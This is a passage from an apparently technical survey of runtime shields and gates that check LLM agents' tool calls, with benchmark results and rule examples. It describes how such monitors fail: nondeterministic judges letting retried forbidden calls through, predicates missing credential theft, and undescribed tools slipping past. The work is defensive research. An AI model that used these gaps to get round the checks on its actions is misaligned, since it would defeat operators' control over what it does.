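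In the business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. MENTOR instead suggests booking the same flight in economy.

Anand and colleagues tested three of these designs under the same conditions. The table shows how often single runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, succeeded in four groups of tasks.

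| Tasks | No shield | Progent | AgentSpec | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62% | 66% | 71% | 80% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 48% | 45% | 54% | 78% |
| Retail | 31% | 33% | 47% | 53% |
| Airline | 46% | 45% | 51% | 75% |
| Average seconds per call | 13.1 | 40.1 | 13.5 | 11.5 |

The rules for AgentSpec came from MENTOR's own translation procedure, so better rules might have improved AgentSpec's scores. Progent is slow here because of the model that maintains its rules. MENTOR also helped Claude Haiku 4.5, though less. It raised the model's success by 2, 9 and 12 points in the first three groups and not at all on the airline tasks.

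MENTOR's decisions follow fixed rules, but some of the facts they rely on come from a language model that labels the user's request and any tool results written in ordinary language. Whether the shield works can depend on the quality of these labels. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, Qwen3-8B succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks. With each of five open models as the labeller, the figure was between 2% and 7%. A small model trained on GPT-4.1's labels raised it to 68%. On the retail tasks, the choice of labeller made little difference.

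### Rules refined from labelled traces

Fixed rules become less accurate as tools and workloads change. When people approve or reject an agent's actions, their decisions show where the rules are wrong. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses records of such decisions to repair rules written for AgentSpec.

In their example, the original rule flags every script that makes a network call. It wrongly flags nine harmless scripts in which a package manager fetches information about software. AutoSpec searches for a predicate that separates the false alarms from the dangerous scripts and adds it as an exception. The rule also misses a script that steals credentials, because the script reaches the network in a way that the original predicate doesn't detect. AutoSpec adds a second branch for this case:

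```
( network_call ∧ ¬package_manager )
    ∨ ( reads_credentials ∧ external_host )
```

The search uses inductive logic programming, which looks for the shortest combination of given predicates that fits the examples. AutoSpec tries the resulting edits on the labelled traces, keeps the best one and repeats. People can read the final rule and object to it. A security reviewer might well object to this one, because a package manager can also install malicious software.

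The table compares the original expert rules with the refined ones.

| Agent | Harmless traces flagged | Dangerous traces missed |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 31 → 2 | 1 → 0 |
| Household robot | 0 → 4 | 35 → 3 |

Ma and colleagues describe these as results on traces that AutoSpec had not used for refinement. But the household figures cover 52 dangerous traces, as many as the whole data set contains, so AutoSpec probably used at least some of them for refinement too. The coding test may also be easier than real work, because the researchers had a model write the harmless programs so that they avoided the security predicates. The experiment classified finished traces and didn't measure whether better rules help agents complete tasks. The refined rules take no longer to run than the originals, since only the repair involves a search.

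AutoSpec can combine existing predicates but can't create new ones. If nobody has written a predicate for "this is the only copy", AutoSpec can't produce a rule that protects the last copy of a file, however many labels it is given.

### Warning before a violation

All the shields described so far check a call against conditions that already hold. ProbGuard estimates how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state later. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving briefly doesn't break the rule, but it makes a violation more likely.

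A person chooses the predicates to track, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. A program then counts how often recorded runs moved from one combination of predicate values to another. In these runs, 31 of the 184 moves from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to a state with the stove on, so the estimated probability is 16.85%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

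Transitions that nobody has recorded would get a probability of zero. To avoid this, ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation of each transition that a person has marked as possible:

```
P(i → j)  =  ( observed moves from i to j  +  1 )
             ───────────────────────────────────────────────
             ( all moves from i  +  number of possible next states )
```

If none of 100 moves from a state led to a fire, and four next states are possible, the estimated probability of a fire is 1/104, or about 1%. This estimate is crude but useful when few accidents have been recorded.

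While an agent works, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.9 and a robot that plans to leave the kitchen has a 0.86 probability of staying safe, ProbGuard adds a warning to the model's prompt. The robot can ignore the warning, but a developer can choose to halt the robot instead of warning it.

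On household tasks, warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.4%, and the agent still completed 80.4% of the tasks it completed unguarded. The strictest version, which halts the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with warnings. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on seven driving scenarios, using the Apollo driving system, which contains no language model. At a threshold that raised no false alarms, warnings came as early as 15.84 seconds before the violation, but in one scenario only a hundredth of a second before. They learned each model from 30 traces, far fewer than their statistical guarantee requires. For driving, they also estimated transition probabilities from plain frequencies, so a transition absent from those traces counted as impossible.

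The chain describes the agent and its surroundings together, without separately describing what each tool call does. Replacing the agent's language model could therefore make its probabilities wrong even if every tool stayed the same. A description of a tool's effects would remain valid because it doesn't depend on which agent makes the call.

### When blocking a call helps the agent

AgentSpec's household rules and ProbGuard's warnings both reduced the number of tasks completed, but Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that simple gates can increase it. They studied 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The tools in τ²-bench carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures, the agent left the database in a wrong state and no tool reported an error.

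The four gates are short Python functions that read the proposed call and the current database. One blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flown segments make the reservation eligible. When a gate blocks a call, it returns a reason so the agent can try something else.

With GPT-4o mini, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 750 runs. On the 26 tasks where a gate blocked at least one call, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The change on the other tasks was small enough to be due to chance. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. With GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this experiment was not repeated, and the confidence interval for the gain starts at 0.4 percentage points.

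A forbidden cancellation leaves the database permanently wrong, so the task fails even if the agent does everything else correctly. Blocking the call gives the agent another chance. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them did so in at most 1 of 16. The gate checks the facts in the database, so the lie doesn't affect its result.

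Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate. In an audit, Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the call. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, compared with only 2 of 42 by a gate for baggage changes. An agent can still fail the task after a correct block. In one case, it kept repeating a blocked call and failed all five attempts.

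Gates did not improve results on a set of retail tasks, where the success rate was 62.5% without them and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The retail tools already reject forbidden requests, so the gates repeated existing checks. One gate also had a bug that blocked valid retries.

Regression would add little for a policy about a single tool. If the safety constraint is "no ineligible reservation is ever newly cancelled", regressing it through the cancellation tool produces the same condition that the researchers wrote by hand.

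### The designs side by side

The last column of this table shows whether a shield always makes the same decision when given the same call, trace and state.

| Design | What it checks | Who writes the rules | Reads world state? | Models tool effects? | Deterministic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | events, arguments and trace | people or a language model | if a predicate looks it up | no | yes, unless a rule has a model reconsider |
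| Progent | the arguments of one call | a language model, during the task | no | no | only until the model changes the rules |
| Agent-C | order of calls, arguments and results | people or a language model | yes | no | yes |
| ShieldAgent | actions, against weighted rules | a language model, from policy documents | what the agent observes | no | no |
| MENTOR | order of calls, arguments and unfinished duties | a language model, from a manual | only through tool results | no | yes, once a model has labelled the text |
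| AutoSpec | the same as AgentSpec | people, with automatic repairs | if a predicate looks it up | no | yes |
| ProbGuard | the chance of a later violation | people define "unsafe", and a program learns the probabilities | yes | only mixed with the agent's behaviour | yes, for a given model |
| Reddy and colleagues' gates | one call and the database | people | yes | no | yes |

The main practical advantage of these designs is that none requires a complete account of what a tool changes. The developer who wrote the cancellation gate had to know the airline's refund policy but not how cancelling affects seat maps, loyalty points or crew schedules. Developers can also protect one dangerous tool first and leave the others for later. AgentSpec already works with LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, and developers can put its rules in front of a remote service whose code is private.

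Shields also suit policies about procedure, such as "Get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking." This policy depends on what the agent did earlier, so a rule over the trace can express it directly. Deriving the same check from effects would require adding confirmations to the state and describing which calls create them.

### One budget, written twice

The daily cap from the first section shows what a developer gives up by leaving out effects. No recipient may get more than 500 in a day, and at first the agent has a single payment tool, `Transfer`. In AgentSpec's notation, the rule could be:

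```
rule @daily_cap
trigger
    Transfer
check
    over_daily_cap
enforce
    stop
end
```

The predicate `over_daily_cap` is a Python function that adds the proposed amount to the total of the day's earlier `Transfer` calls to the same recipient and compares the sum with 500.

The derived version starts from a constraint and an effect description:

```
constraint:       total(r) ≤ 500   for every recipient r
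Transfer(r, v):   total(r)  becomes  total(r) + v

unsafe when:      total(r) + v > 500
```

As long as `Transfer` is the only way to pay, the two versions make the same decisions, and the shield rule is quicker to write. Now somebody installs a second tool, `pay_invoice(i)`, which takes an invoice number and pays the supplier named on the invoice. For the derived version, its author adds one description:

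```
pay_invoice(i):   total(payee(i))  becomes  total(payee(i)) + amount(i)

unsafe when:      total(payee(i)) + amount(i) > 500
```

The second condition follows from the description and the existing constraint. Nobody has to edit the constraint or the condition for `Transfer`. If nobody edits the shield rule either, the two versions start to disagree. Suppose the agent makes three payments to one supplier:

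| Call | Day's total if it runs | Old shield rule | Derived conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Transfer` of 150 | 150 | allows it | allow it |
| `pay_invoice` for 300 | 450 | doesn't check it | allow it |
| `Transfer` of 100 | 550 | allows it, having counted 250 | refuse it |

The new tool causes two problems for the shield. The trigger doesn't cover `pay_invoice`, so the shield would allow an invoice of any size. The predicate also leaves invoices out of its sum, so the old rule now gives wrong results for the old tool. Adding a trigger for `pay_invoice` fixes only the first problem, and reading the day's total from the bank, as Agent-C's `state(...)` could, fixes only the second.

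The rule could be written to run before every action and call a function that returns how much money the action would send, and to whom. The shield would handle both tools correctly once that function covered them. But the function would be an effect description for payments, written in Python, so this adopts the other approach for one kind of effect. That may be a good compromise for a company whose main worry is spending.

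The derived version depends just as much on somebody describing the new tool. If `pay_invoice` has no description and the gate treats this as "no effect", it will allow every payment. The gate has to refuse or escalate calls to undescribed tools. A shield can do the same with tools that no rule mentions.

### What a gate can enforce

A gate that can only refuse calls cannot enforce some policies, however good its rules. One is a duty with no deadline, such as Ray's payment confirmation, because no single call violates it. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent must close every file it opens. After opening a file, the agent can always close it later, so Agent-C never refuses a call because of this rule.

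The end of the session can serve as a deadline for the agent's duties. MENTOR refuses the call that ends a task while duties remain open, and Agent-C ends with an error if the agent stops too early. Neither can make the agent perform its duties, and in one of its benchmarks MENTOR lets the agent stop after 25 calls even if duties remain open. AgentSpec has an option to run a fixed action itself, which could turn off a stove or close a file, provided that the action works.

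A second limit is that predicates can return wrong results. If an effect is reversible, a later check can find the mistake and undo the effect. If it isn't, the gate has to block every harmful call before it runs, even if that means refusing some harmless ones.

Whether a predicate's mistakes are tolerable therefore depends on where it stands in the rule. Another example from Ma and colleagues flags destructive commands unless they concern temporary files:

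```
refuse  if  destructive ∧ ¬temporary_file
```

For `destructive`, a false "yes" causes a needless refusal and a false "no" lets a deletion through. The risk is reversed for `temporary_file`, where a false "yes" exposes a real document to deletion. An author who wants a guarantee therefore has to make `destructive` too broad and `temporary_file` too narrow. Broadening both or narrowing both would leave some unsafe deletions possible. A single accuracy figure for a predicate doesn't distinguish false "yes" answers from false "no" answers.

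When a language model judges whether to allow a call, its mistakes can also vary between attempts. Anand and colleagues tested DynaGuard, which uses a specialised model to judge every call. It blocked the forbidden business-class request in 12 runs and allowed it in 2. If each attempt had the same independent chance of getting through, an agent that tried five times would succeed about 54% of the time. Agents often retried blocked calls in these tests. A deterministic gate returns the same decision as long as the facts stay the same, so retrying doesn't get a blocked call through.

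For the same reason, it matters whether a gate allows or refuses a call when its own code crashes. Reddy and colleagues' gates allow the call, which avoids needless refusals and suits an experiment about task success. For a payment or a deletion without a backup, the gate should refuse the call or ask a person, because nobody can repair the damage.
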